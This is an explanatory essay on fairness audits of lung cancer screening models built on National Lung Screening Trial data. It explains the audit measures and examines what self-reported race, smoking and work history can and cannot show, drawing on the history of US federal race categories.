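# Self-reported race, smoking and work history in clinical research data, and what they allow a fairness audit of medical AI to show

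## What a fairness audit does, shown on an audit of lung cancer models

A fairness audit compares an AI model's performance across groups of patients to find out whether it works less well for some groups. For example, the model might miss more cancers among men than among women, or raise more false alarms among people who left school early. An overall accuracy figure can hide such differences, since a model may fail a small group badly with little effect on the average. For every patient, the auditor needs the model's output, the true diagnosis and a record of the patient's group, which usually comes from a box ticked on a form.

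In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested three models that estimate a person's risk of lung cancer. They ran the models on 5,911 chest scans from 3,492 people and compared the results by sex, race, age, education and body size. They found several gaps, meaning differences in a model's performance between two groups. The widest was by race, with one model catching 69% of the cancers among White participants and 39% among Black participants.

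### The trial and the three models

All the scans came from the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which compared two ways of looking for lung cancer in people without symptoms. The trial enrolled 53,454 current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 and randomly assigned them to two groups for three yearly screens. Half had ordinary chest X-rays, and half had low-dose computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the whole chest. Participants had to have smoked at least 30 pack-years. A pack-year is one pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so a person who had smoked one pack a day for 30 years met this requirement, as did a person who had smoked two packs a day for 15.

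CT screening reduced deaths from lung cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *National Lung Screening Trial* reports 17.6 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people in the CT group and 20.7 in the X-ray group over about seven years. The review *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that, with longer follow-up, CT screening prevented one death for every 303 people screened. However, 24.2% of the CT screens came back positive, and most positive screens led to further tests. A model that could tell dangerous findings from harmless ones would spare patients and radiologists much of this testing.

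The trial also collected the data that developers of such models need: scans, diagnoses and a long questionnaire on each participant's background, smoking, jobs and past illnesses. Few other screening datasets are as large or as detailed, so the trial supplied the training data for two of the three models and the test data for all three.

Sybil is a deep learning model, a neural network that learns its own features from images. It takes only a complete CT scan and returns the probability of lung cancer within each of one to six years. Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) developed it on NLST scans. Gaur and colleagues used its one-year score.

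Venkadesh21 is also a deep learning model, but it uses much less of the scan. A human reader first marks each nodule, a small spot of dense tissue that may be cancer, and the model then scores a block of the image around it. Venkadesh, Setio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, trained the model on 16,077 nodules from the NLST, of which 1,249 were malignant. When a scan showed several nodules, Gaur and colleagues used the highest score for the whole scan.

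PanCan2b, a version of the Brock model, is far simpler. It is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of known risk factors into a probability. The factors include age, sex, family history, emphysema and the size, type and position of the nodule. Its developers fitted the weights to data from a Canadian screening study, and the British Thoracic Society recommends it for managing nodules.

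Gaur and colleagues deliberately chose two models whose training data came from the same source, the NLST. The same gap in both models would suggest a problem with the NLST data, while a gap in only one would suggest a problem with how its developers built or trained it. To avoid testing Sybil on scans it had trained on, they removed all of those scans. For Venkadesh21 they used cross-validation scores, in which each scan is scored by versions of the model that were not trained on it.

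### The measures, worked from counts

Each model returns a score between 0 and 1. A clinic turns that score into a decision by setting a threshold. Staff follow up patients whose scores reach the threshold and leave the others on the normal schedule. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

At a threshold of 0.222, Venkadesh21 flagged about 11 of the 28 scans from participants recorded as Black who had lung cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of scans from people with cancer that it flags, was therefore 0.39. It left unflagged about 149 of the 160 scans from Black participants without cancer, so its specificity, the share of scans from people without cancer that it leaves unflagged, was 0.93. Among White participants, it flagged about 366 of 530 scans with cancer, a sensitivity of 0.69, and left unflagged about 4,490 of 4,993 scans without cancer, a specificity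 of 0.90. Gaur and colleagues report the proportions, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

The sensitivity of 0.39 is calculated only from scans with cancer, so the 160 scans without cancer do not affect it. Adding a thousand healthy Black participants would have made the estimate of specificity much more precise without reducing the uncertainty about sensitivity. In the comparison of sensitivity by race, the figure for Black participants comes from just 28 scans, and possibly from fewer than 28 people, since a participant could contribute more than one scan.

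The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The scans from Black participants form 28 × 160 = 4,480 pairs of one scan with cancer and one without. Venkadesh21's AUROC of 0.82 in this group means that it scored the scan with cancer higher in about 3,670 of those pairs, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would rank about half the pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would rank them all correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

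Both scans in each of these pairs come from the same group, so lowering every score in the group by the same amount leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If a model gave every Black participant a score 0.1 lower than it should, the AUROC would stay at 0.82, but fewer of those participants would reach the common threshold and sensitivity would drop. Two groups can thus have the same AUROC and very different chances of having a cancer caught.

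All these figures come from a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Gaur and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample at random from the data, putting each item back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the measure, and the spread of the results over 1,000 rounds gives the interval. The interval for sensitivity was 0.65 to 0.73 among White participants and 0.23 to 0.59 among Black participants (one of the audit's tables gives 0.21 as the lower end). The range for Black participants corresponds to catching about 6 to 17 of 28 scans.

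Even these intervals may be a little too narrow. Scans of the same person are more alike than scans of different people, so 5,911 scans from 3,492 people carry less information than 5,911 scans from 5,911 people. A bootstrap that resampled people, keeping all of each person's scans together, rather than single scans would account for this.

### Groups, thresholds and gaps

In the first stage of the audit, Gaur and colleagues looked for gaps between groups, dividing the scans in seven ways. They split participants near the middle for age (61 years), height (68 inches) and weight (180 pounds), and at a body mass index of 25, the World Health Organization's threshold for overweight. They divided education by whether participants had finished high school. Sex already had two values in the data. Race had six, but they compared only White and Black participants because the other groups had too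 few cancers to analyse. This excluded 200 scans, 23 of them from people with cancer, from the racial comparison.

The audit measured sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds. The first was the score at which a model flagged 90% of all the scans with cancer in the dataset, about 523 of 581. The second was the score at which it did not flag 90% of the cancer-free scans, which still means about 533 false alarms among 5,330. The third was a fixed score of 6%, taken from the International Lung Screening Trial, where patients with a PanCan2b score of 6% or more return for a new scan after three months instead of a year or two. For Sybil, this third threshold added almost nothing because its threshold for 90% specificity was already 5.8%.

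White participants supplied 93% of the scans, so a threshold that produces 90% specificity overall in practice produces about 90% for White participants. The threshold isn't adjusted for the other groups, so their sensitivity and specificity may differ. A clinic would have the same problem, since it would normally apply one threshold to everybody.

Gaur and colleagues called a difference in AUROC significant if its p-value was below .05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ. They called a difference in sensitivity or specificity substantial if the two groups' confidence intervals did not overlap. The overlap rule is stricter, and it can miss quite large differences when groups are small, because their confidence intervals are wide.

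The main results for sex and race, from Gaur and colleagues, were these:

| Model | Groups compared | AUROC | Sensitivity at 90% overall specificity | Specificity at 90% overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | women / men | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.46 |
| Venkadesh21 | women / men | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| PanCan2b | women / men | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.50 |
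| Sybil | White / Black | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.59 |
| Venkadesh21 | White / Black | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.66 / 0.73 |
| PanCan2b | White / Black | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.37 |

Sybil's gap between the sexes is the firmest finding. Its AUROC was 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men (p < .001), and it missed more cancers in men at one threshold and raised more false alarms for them at another. This is surprising because men made up about 59% of Sybil's training scans, and people who work on fairness often assume that a model will do worst for the group least represented in its training data. Venkadesh21 was trained on a similar proportion of men and had an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes. Given the audit's design, this suggests that the gap comes from how Sybil works rather than from the make-up of the trial.

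PanCan2b had nearly the same AUROC for women (0.78) and men (0.79). At a fixed threshold, however, it caught 47% of women's cancers and 33% of men's, and gave many more false alarms among women. The likely reason is that its formula adds 0.6011 for female sex. Because the model is a logistic regression, this multiplies a woman's predicted odds of cancer by about 1.8 compared with an otherwise identical man. It raises every woman's score without changing the order of scores within either sex, so the AUROC for each sex stays the same.

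Venkadesh21's racial gap may have a similar cause. Its AUROC was 0.89 for White and 0.82 for Black participants, but the difference was not significant (p = .14). At 90% overall specificity, its sensitivity was 0.69 for White and 0.39 for Black participants, and Gaur and colleagues counted this as a gap because the confidence intervals did not overlap. At the other two thresholds, sensitivity was again lower for Black participants (0.82 against 0.90, and 0.75 against 0.89) and specificity was higher, but the intervals overlapped. A model that flags a smaller share of one group, among people with and without cancer, is probably giving that group lower scores overall. The AUROC figures do not establish whether Venkadesh21 also ranks Black participants less accurately.

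Venkadesh21 and Sybil differ less than the audit's verdicts suggest. Gaur and colleagues report no comparable racial gap for Sybil, whose sensitivities at the same threshold were 0.59 for White participants and 0.43 for Black participants. Sybil detected cancer in about 12 of the 28 scans from Black participants with cancer, and Venkadesh21 in about 11. The main difference is that Venkadesh21 had higher sensitivity for White participants. But Sybil had higher specificity for Black participants at 90% overall sensitivity (0.59 against 0.50), and that difference passes the overlap rule.

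The differences between groups were most consistent for education. At 90% overall sensitivity, every model raised false alarms more often among people who had not finished high school. Specificity was 0.55 for this group and 0.67 for other participants with Venkadesh21, 0.36 and 0.51 with Sybil, and 0.36 and 0.45 with PanCan2b. All three models also had lower specificity for older participants and those with a lower body mass index.

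Testing three models on seven divisions gives 21 comparisons of AUROC alone, and at the .05 level about one of those would be significant by chance. Three were significant, namely Sybil by sex, Sybil by height and PanCan2b by body mass index. All three had p-values of .001 or less, which is significant even under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides .05 by 21, so chance is a poor explanation for them. However, Sybil's gap by height largely repeats its gap by sex, because 76% of the men and only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches.

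It is less certain how well these figures apply to other scans. Mikhael and colleagues had reported a one-year AUROC of 0.92 for Sybil on other NLST scans, higher than the audit found for either sex. Two features of the audit's test set probably explain part of the drop. Its scans were all chosen because they showed nodules, which makes healthy cases harder to tell from diseased ones. The audit also counted a scan as malignant if the patient received a lung cancer diagnosis at all, while Sybil's one-year score covers only the following twelve months. Sybil can perform even worse on hospital patients, with a one-year AUROC of 0.67 in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025).

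Gaps also vary with the test population. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* (Simon, Mikhael and colleagues, 2023) tested Sybil on 10,573 scans from a US health system and found an AUROC of 0.89 for both sexes at one year. At six years it was 0.87 for women and 0.79 for men, a gap much like the one in the audit. The audit's definition of a malignant scan had no one-year limit, so the two results may conflict less than they first appear to. On race, ILCN, a lung cancer news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Sybil's six-year predictions showed minimal bias in a diverse screening population in Chicago. The University of Illinois Cancer Center's *Promising AI Tool for Lung Cancer* describes that population as predominantly Black.

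### What the auditors took as given

Every number so far depends on records that Gaur and colleagues did not make and could not check. The diagnosis determines whether a scan counts towards sensitivity or specificity. They assumed that the trial's diagnoses were correct because judging the NLST's diagnostic procedure was outside the scope of their study. That assumption is reasonable for a trial that offered everyone in the CT group the same screens, but it can mislead in other data. If doctors investigate one group less thoroughly, some of its cancers are recorded as healthy cases, and a model that misses them is scored as correct.

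The audit uses the group label to assign each scan to a row of the table. For race, the label is the participant's race as recorded in the trial's dataset. Clinical factors, such as smoking, work history and earlier illnesses, enter only in the second stage, where Gaur and colleagues asked whether differences in health or exposure could explain the gaps. They judged several gaps unfair where they found no such explanation. Some of the clinical factors, like emphysema and nodule size, come from the scan, while others come from the participant's memory.

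Gaur and colleagues acknowledge that race, current smoking, work history and previous diagnoses were "self-reported by NLST participants" and limited to the questions in the trial's questionnaire. They add that racial categories are "imprecisely defined" and depend on the social setting in which someone collects the data. They do not estimate how much either problem affects their results.

Any such estimate has to distinguish a measurement's reliability from its validity. Reliability is whether repeating the measurement gives the same answer, and validity is whether it captures what it is used to stand for. A man who smoked two packs a day but writes "one pack" on every form gives a perfectly reliable answer, yet his pack-years come out at half the true figure. Good reliability therefore doesn't guarantee validity, but poor reliability limits it, because an answer that changes at random from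 one form to the next cannot closely track what it is meant to measure.

A smoking history can be right or wrong, because a patient smoked some number of cigarettes whether or not anybody counted them. Self-reported race has no such number behind it, and its validity depends on how an auditor uses it. The box a woman ticks may record very well how she thinks of herself but rather badly where her ancestors lived, how a receptionist treats her or what she breathed at work. The box is a nearly direct measure for an auditor who claims only that a model misses more cancers among people who call themselves Black. To explain why the model misses them, the auditor has to use the box as a proxy for something else, and how good a proxy it is differs from one explanation to the next.

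## What a race category records, and what it does not

A column headed "race" can record any of several things about a person. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, the sociologist Roth (2016) distinguishes racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry. These usually match, but not always, and Roth argues that the choice of measure can change how much racial inequality a researcher finds.

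Suppose a man with brown skin and both African and Spanish ancestors moves from the Dominican Republic to New York. When an interviewer asks his race without offering options, he answers "Dominican". A clinic's form has no such box, so he ticks "White". The receptionist, going by his appearance, would have ticked "Black". He expects strangers to assume he is Hispanic. None of these answers is a mistake. Mickel (2024) notes in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that people in the Dominican Republic use "Black" to describe Haitians, so a Dominican may have good reason not to tick that box.

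*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) adapts Roth's scheme for people who audit algorithms. The table below follows the paper's and adds ancestry and ethnicity.

| Dimension | What it records | Usual way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person thinks of themselves, in their own words | An open question |
| Self-reported race | The category or categories a person chooses from those on a form | A tick-box question |
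| Observed race | The category another person assigns | An interviewer's or clerk's judgement |
| Reflected race | The race a person expects others to see | "What race do most people think you are?" |
| Skin colour and other appearance | Physical traits, with no need for a category | A colour chart, an instrument or a rater |
| Genetic ancestry | Where a person's ancestors probably lived | Comparison of DNA with reference samples |
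| Ethnicity | Shared language, religion or customs | A question on origin or descent |

Each measure suits some purposes better than others. A study of whether doctors take Black patients' symptoms less seriously needs observed race, because doctors react to what they see and hear. Self-reported race suits counts of disease and death, because those statistics rely on similar forms. Reflected race helps explain why some people expect discrimination and others do not.

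People of the same ethnicity can differ in race. A Latino patient may be Black, White or neither, and Mickel warns that a single "Latinx" category hides how a model performs on darker-skinned Latinos. Genetic ancestry is a matter of degree, and most human genetic variation lies within races rather than between them. Were, Li and colleagues therefore warn developers against using race as a stand-in for genetic ancestry in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025).

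Auditors often do not know how race was recorded in their data. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists used records from a Florida sheriff's office to compare its scores for Black and White defendants. One of them later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people by race. Police may ask the person, copy a state record or judge by eye, and a person's recorded race can differ between records within one jurisdiction.

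### How often the answers change

The working paper *America's Churning Races* (2014) linked people's answers in the 2000 US census to their answers in 2010. About 9.8 million people, or 6% of those linked, gave a different race or Hispanic origin the second time. The linked records did not represent the whole population, so 6% is not a national rate.

Some groups change their answers far more than others. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that only 40% of people who gave more than one race in the 2000 US census did so again in a follow-up survey. Between 55% and 78% of minority respondents answered consistently. In Australia, about 10% of people who identified as Indigenous in 2006 had moved to a non-Indigenous category or left the question blank by 2011, according to *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*.

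Immigrants' answers also shift as they settle. In *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, Chen and Li (2025) grouped immigrants by year of arrival and compared their answers in yearly surveys from 2000 to 2021. Deaths and departures shrink each group over time, so if the number of people in a racial category grows, some have probably changed their answer. Chen and Li found that, over time, more people chose White together with another race and more wrote in their own answer. But the surveys did not follow individuals, and changes to the form or to how written answers were coded could explain some of the growth.

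The race that an observer records for a person can also change. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) used a survey that had followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 22 years old. At the end of almost every interview until 1998, the interviewer classified the respondent as black, white or other. From one survey to the next, 6% of the classifications changed, and 20% of respondents were reclassified at least once. Recording errors explain little of this, since the interviewers also recorded each person's sex, and that changed only 0.27% of the time.

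Saperstein and Penner argued that social position affects racial classification. People who had lost their jobs, gone to prison or fallen into poverty were more likely afterwards to be seen as Black, or less likely to be seen as white, even allowing for their earlier classification. If so, in an audit that relies on a clerk's judgement of race, some patients would be in the Black group partly because they were poor, and a gap due to poverty would appear to be due to race.

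Other sociologists disputed both the amount of change and its cause. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology* summarises a reply by Alba, Lindeman and Insolera, who found "very little fluidity" among non-Hispanic Black and White respondents. *Still Searching for a True Race?* (Saperstein and Penner, 2016) gives figures that support this finding. Interviewers changed the category of 87% of the respondents who had reported a Hispanic origin, but of only 8% of the others. Hispanic respondents were about a sixth of the sample but roughly two thirds of those whose category changed. The interviewers had no Hispanic box, so they had to classify these respondents as black, white or other.

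The evidence on social position is weaker still. Hannon and DeFina (2015), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, reanalysed the same survey and found that respondents were no more likely to be classified as black when they were interviewed in jail or prison. They considered only one part of the original analysis suitable, a comparison of each person with themselves at different times, which removes the influence of lasting traits such as skin colour. In Saperstein and Penner's own later models, that comparison reduces the link between unemployment and classification as white by more than 90%.

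The researchers have better support from an experiment they ran with psychologists. Volunteers saw the same faces above either a business suit or a janitor's coveralls and used a computer mouse to classify them by race. The clothes changed some classifications. Even when a volunteer chose "white" for a face above coveralls, the mouse drifted closer to the "black" box. Clothing can therefore affect a quick judgement of race, although the survey does not show that social position often changes a person's recorded category.

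Self-reported race is fairly reliable for an audit that compares only Black and White patients. Between 1979 and 2002, only about 1.6% of respondents in the survey switched into or out of the Black category in their own answers. Self-reported race is much less reliable for multiracial, Hispanic and Native American patients.

### The argument from social contingency

Reliable answers about race do not settle whether a medical audit should use it. One argument against using it starts from the fact that people invented the categories and could have drawn them differently.

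Premise 1: Social convention determines who belongs to a race category, and the convention varies between countries and over time.

Premise 2: A person can therefore change category without any change in their body.

The third premise is that a medical model's errors depend on the patient's body and on the images and records clinicians make of it, not on the convention for assigning race categories.

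Interim conclusion: Race categories do not mark differences that could lead a model to make errors.

Premise 4: An audit should compare only groups that differ in something that could lead a model to make errors.

Conclusion: Race categories are unfit for audits.

The race category recorded for a person can depend on when and where it is recorded. Saperstein and Penner note that the US census could have recorded the same person as "Hindu" in 1920, "White" in 1940, "Other" in 1960 and "Asian" in 1980. In the late nineteenth century, someone could be legally black in one American state but not in another. Mickel compares three countries that all use the category "Black". In Australia it includes Aboriginal people, whom Americans would not call Black. In South Africa, people of mixed African descent are usually classed as "Coloured", but most people in the United States would consider them Black.

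A hypothetical woman with lung cancer has one African and one European grandparent on each side of her family. The Venkadesh21 model gives her CT scan, taken in Chicago, a score of 0.15, which is below the audit's threshold of 0.222, so it misses her cancer. If her scan were added to the audit's 28 cancer scans from Black participants, the model would have caught about 11 of 29, and its sensitivity for the group would fall from 0.39 to 0.38. If a hospital in Cape Town audited the same model with the same scan, it would probably count her as Coloured and leave her out of its figure for Black patients.

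The second and third premises imply that her scan, tumour and score are the same in both cities. But the two hospitals' figures for "Black patients" describe different groups of people, so an auditor cannot apply the American figure to South Africa.

Suppose instead that she had grown up in Cape Town under apartheid. The government's racial classification would have restricted where she could live, which schools she could attend and what work she could do. Those restrictions could have affected the air she breathed, the dust she inhaled at work and how soon a doctor investigated her cough. By the age of 60, her lungs might look different on a scan because of decades of treatment under that classification, even though changing the race label on an existing scan does not alter the image.

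The fact that a person can change race category without any bodily change does not show that people in two categories have similar bodies, exposures or medical care on average. Hanna and colleagues, who stress the political history of racial categories more than most writers on algorithms, also argue that race is socially constructed and still has material effects. Were and colleagues cite a report by the US National Academies that describes race as a powerful predictor of unequal treatment and health outcomes.

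A high school diploma is also a social convention, though a less contentious one than race, and legislators could change its requirements. In the lung cancer audit, all three models raised more false alarms among people who had not finished high school, and the fact that the diploma is a convention is no reason to dismiss that finding.

Some critics of racial categories would replace them. Benthall and Haynes proposed using an algorithm to find "race-like" groups in data on segregation, so that auditors could measure inequality without relying on official labels. Hanna and colleagues object that a measure based on where people live may work well for housing but poorly for schools, courts or workplaces. They also expect people to see the new groups as races. More fundamentally, if doctors and employers treat people differently by race, that treatment is harder to find in a dataset without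 race.

### The questions that race can answer

Self-reported race is enough to support a descriptive finding, such as that a model has lower sensitivity among Americans who call themselves Black. An American clinic that plans to use Venkadesh21 can act on such a finding if its patients resemble the trial's participants and report their race on a similar form, whether or not the group is a natural category.

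Race is less useful for identifying causes, because a difference between racial groups may reflect smoking, nodule size, the scanners at particular hospitals or anything else that differs between the groups.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose separating race into its many elements, some of which a researcher can vary or compare. A news summary that Wasow (2015) quotes gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Their proposal responds to the common claim among researchers that race cannot be a cause in an experiment because nobody can assign it.

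In one kind of study, the researcher varies a cue to race and measures how people respond, for example by sending employers matching job applications under different names. A similar study could test the human part of Venkadesh21 by giving readers the same scans under different patient names and checking whether they marked the same nodules. It would not work for Sybil, which has no human reader.

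The other kind of study looks at variation within a racial group. To test whether neighbourhood matters, a researcher could compare Black participants from more polluted areas with Black participants from less polluted ones. Race is the same in both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them. But the audit has 28 cancer scans from Black participants. If they were split evenly, each group would have 14, and one extra detection would change a group's sensitivity by seven percentage points.

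Hanna and colleagues describe scholars who object to the whole approach because they think race shapes a life so thoroughly that it makes no sense to imagine two people identical in everything except race. On this view, an analyst who adjusts for income, neighbourhood and schooling removes much of what race consists of, then reports that race has little remaining effect. Sen and Wasow's designs partly avoid this problem by estimating the effect of one element of race at a time, but those effects may not add up to the effect of living with all the elements together.

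### Pulse oximeters and skin pigment

For some devices, an auditor knows which element of a race category matters. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs the two kinds of light in proportions that depend on how much oxygen it holds. The device measures how much the absorption of each varies with the pulse and converts the ratio of the two variations into an oxygen level. The manufacturer derives this conversion from tests on volunteers whose oxygen levels it also measures in blood samples.

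Melanin, the main skin pigment, also absorbs light. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the conversion may be wrong for people with dark skin. The dangerous error is a reading that is too high, because a patient short of oxygen then appears safe. Oximeters perform worse for Black patients than for White patients, according to Were and colleagues, who attribute this largely to the devices being developed on data from mostly White patients.

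In pulse oximetry, race is a poor proxy for skin pigment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an oximeter misses low oxygen in 20% of patients with dark skin and 5% of patients with lighter skin, whatever their race. Suppose also that 60% of patients who tick "Black" have dark skin, as do 30% of those who tick "Asian" and 2% of those who tick "White".

| Group | Share with dark skin | Missed cases of low oxygen |
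|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 14.0% |
| Asian | 30% | 9.5% |
| White | 2% | 5.3% |
| All patients with dark skin | 100% | 20.0% |
| All patients with lighter skin | 0% | 5.0% |

An audit by race would find a gap of 8.7 percentage points between Black and White patients. This would correctly show a problem but understate it, because the gap by skin colour is 15 points. The figure for Asian patients would look only moderately bad, even though the device would fail a dark-skinned man from southern India as often as a dark-skinned man from Nigeria. Correcting by race would do further harm. If a hospital adjusted the readings of everyone who ticked "Black", it would overcorrect for those with lighter skin and leave the Indian man's readings uncorrected.

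Skin colour is therefore the better grouping for an audit of how well an oximeter works. In Gender Shades, a test of face-analysis software, Buolamwini and Gebru also grouped people by skin type rather than race, partly because they considered race labels unstable. An audit would still need race to find out whether nurses check Black patients' oxygen less often. Skin colour would be of little use in the lung cancer audit, since melanin hardly affects the X-rays that produce a CT scan.

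### Image models that predict race

Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained deep learning models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays from three large American datasets, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.9 when they tested a model on a dataset from a different hospital. Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from such images, and it may seem strange that a computer can if race is a social category.

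In one experiment, Gichoya and colleagues used CT scans from 512 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, 241 Black and 271 White. They trained a model on most of the scans to predict race, and its AUROC on the rest was 0.96. On CT scans from two other hospitals, its AUROC was lower, at 0.87 and 0.90, so part of what the model had learned was probably specific to the trial.

They then tested what the models might be using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted it barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 at best. Diagnoses reached 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mostly show bone, left the models' AUROC at about 0.95. The models could still predict race from images filtered until radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays, and often from only a ninth of the picture. The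 AUROC was 0.75 when the training data had the same mix of diseases in each group, which leaves more room for disease as a partial explanation.

The models may also be detecting how staff took the image. A bedside machine produces a different image from a fixed one, and technicians adjust the exposure to the patient. If Black and White patients tend to be scanned on different machines or at different settings, a model could predict race without using anatomy.

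Gichoya and colleagues tested part of this explanation. Their models still predicted race when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital. This counts against the simplest version, in which each group goes to its own hospital and the model predicts race from the scanner. It does not rule out differences in exposure, positioning or image processing within a hospital. For two of the datasets, the researchers say only that staff "presumably" used the same processes for patients of every race. The weaker results on the other hospitals' CT scans could also mean that the model relied partly on these differences.

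The experiments show that self-reported race is far from arbitrary in these data. If a random 10% of the people in each group had really belonged in the other, even a perfect model could have reached an AUROC of only 0.90. The images differ in some way between people who tick "Black" and people who tick "White", and the difference is consistent enough to hold from one American hospital to another.

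A model's ability to predict recorded race from scans does not show that race is a biological division. A model could learn to tell photographs of French roads from photographs of Belgian ones by the signs and paint, even though treaties set the border. Success with American categories also would not mean that the same model could sort South Africans into South African categories. The CT experiment used only two groups, and the study excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently.

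The results are also limited as evidence about diagnostic models, because Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, whereas Sybil and Venkadesh21 were trained to predict cancer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish any new racial disparities in performance, yet they also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", which their experiments do not test. The same signal might influence a cancer model's scores, or it might have no effect because it does not help to find tumours. Sybil and Venkadesh21 were both trained on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, so the signal was available to them. To find out whether it lowers Venkadesh21's scores for Black participants, a researcher would have to change the signal in a scan, leave the nodule alone and see whether the score changed.

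## Who sets the official categories, and how they have changed

Most American trials offer the same few race categories because one government office sets them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues Statistical Policy Directive 15, which lists the minimum categories federal agencies must use when they collect data on race and ethnicity. An agency may ask for more detail if the detailed answers can be grouped into the official categories, and it may decide not to ask about race at all. In the latest version, OMB (2024) calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and presents them as a common language for federal data.

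Researchers get these categories from the agencies that fund them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has to account for who takes part in the studies it funds, so it asks investigators to count participants in the official categories. The simplest way to produce those counts is to use the same categories on the trial's own form. The National Lung Screening Trial, which the NIH's cancer institute funded, enrolled people from 2002 to 2004, when the 1997 version of the directive applied.

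### The 1977, 1997 and 2024 versions

OMB wrote the first version of the directive in 1977, largely because agencies had new civil rights laws to enforce and needed figures they could compare. OMB has revised it twice since.

| Version | Minimum categories | One question or two | More than one box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Race: American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White. Ethnicity: Hispanic origin; not of Hispanic origin | Two preferred, one allowed | No |
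| 1997 | Race: five groups, because Asian became separate from Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; Black became "Black or African American". Ethnicity: Hispanic or Latino; not Hispanic or Latino | Two when people answer for themselves, ethnicity first | Yes for race, no for ethnicity |
| 2024 | Seven categories of equal standing: the five races from 1997, plus Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African | One | Yes |

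In 1977, OMB told agencies to put a person of mixed origin in the one category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". That rule depends on how other people see the person, so it is closer to observed race than to self-reported race. At its next review, OMB (1994) acknowledged complaints that the categories no longer reflected the country's diversity. The 1997 version made self-identification the preferred method and let people choose several races. It still allowed an observer to decide where that was more practical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

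The 2024 version merges the two questions into one and asks for more detail by default. Under "Black or African American", for example, a form lists African American, Jamaican, Haitian, Nigerian, Ethiopian and Somali. Agencies that run statistical surveys must also record how they obtained the answers, whether from the person, someone who knows the person, older records or an observer. An auditor could use that information to tell whether a dataset holds self-reported or observed race.

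Small changes in wording can alter the answers. OMB's advisers wanted the form to include the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group." When researchers tested it, noticeably fewer people chose more than one group, so OMB left the sentence out.

### Two patients under the three versions

Two hypothetical people fill in a form under each of the three versions of the official categories. One is a woman in Detroit whose parents are from Lebanon, and the other is a man in Houston whose parents are from Mexico.

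The woman is White under the 1977 and 1997 versions, regardless of how she identifies. The 1997 definition of White, reproduced in the Department of the Interior's *Standards for Maintaining, Collecting, and Presenting Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity*, covers people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa, as did the 1977 definition. Under the 2024 version she can tick "Middle Eastern or North African", and if she ticks only that box, she is no longer counted as White. In the Census Bureau's tests, most people who identified as Armenian, Somali or Sudanese did not choose the new category.

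In 1977, the man's classification depends on whether the form asks about race and Hispanic origin in two questions or one. With two questions, he is recorded as being of Hispanic origin and as belonging to one of the four races, perhaps White. With one, he is recorded only as Hispanic, because the White and Black categories exclude Hispanic people. Two agencies could therefore follow the same directive in the same year and disagree about whether he is White.

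A Hispanic patient filling in the 1997 form first answers that he is Hispanic or Latino and then has to choose a race, though he may not see himself in any of the five listed. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic respondents, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were counted only under "Some Other Race", a box that the census adds to the official list. If a trial's form lacks that box, he may tick "White" or leave the question blank. An audit comparing Black and White patients would include him if he ticked "White" but not if he left the question blank. On the 2024 form, he can tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and his answer is complete.

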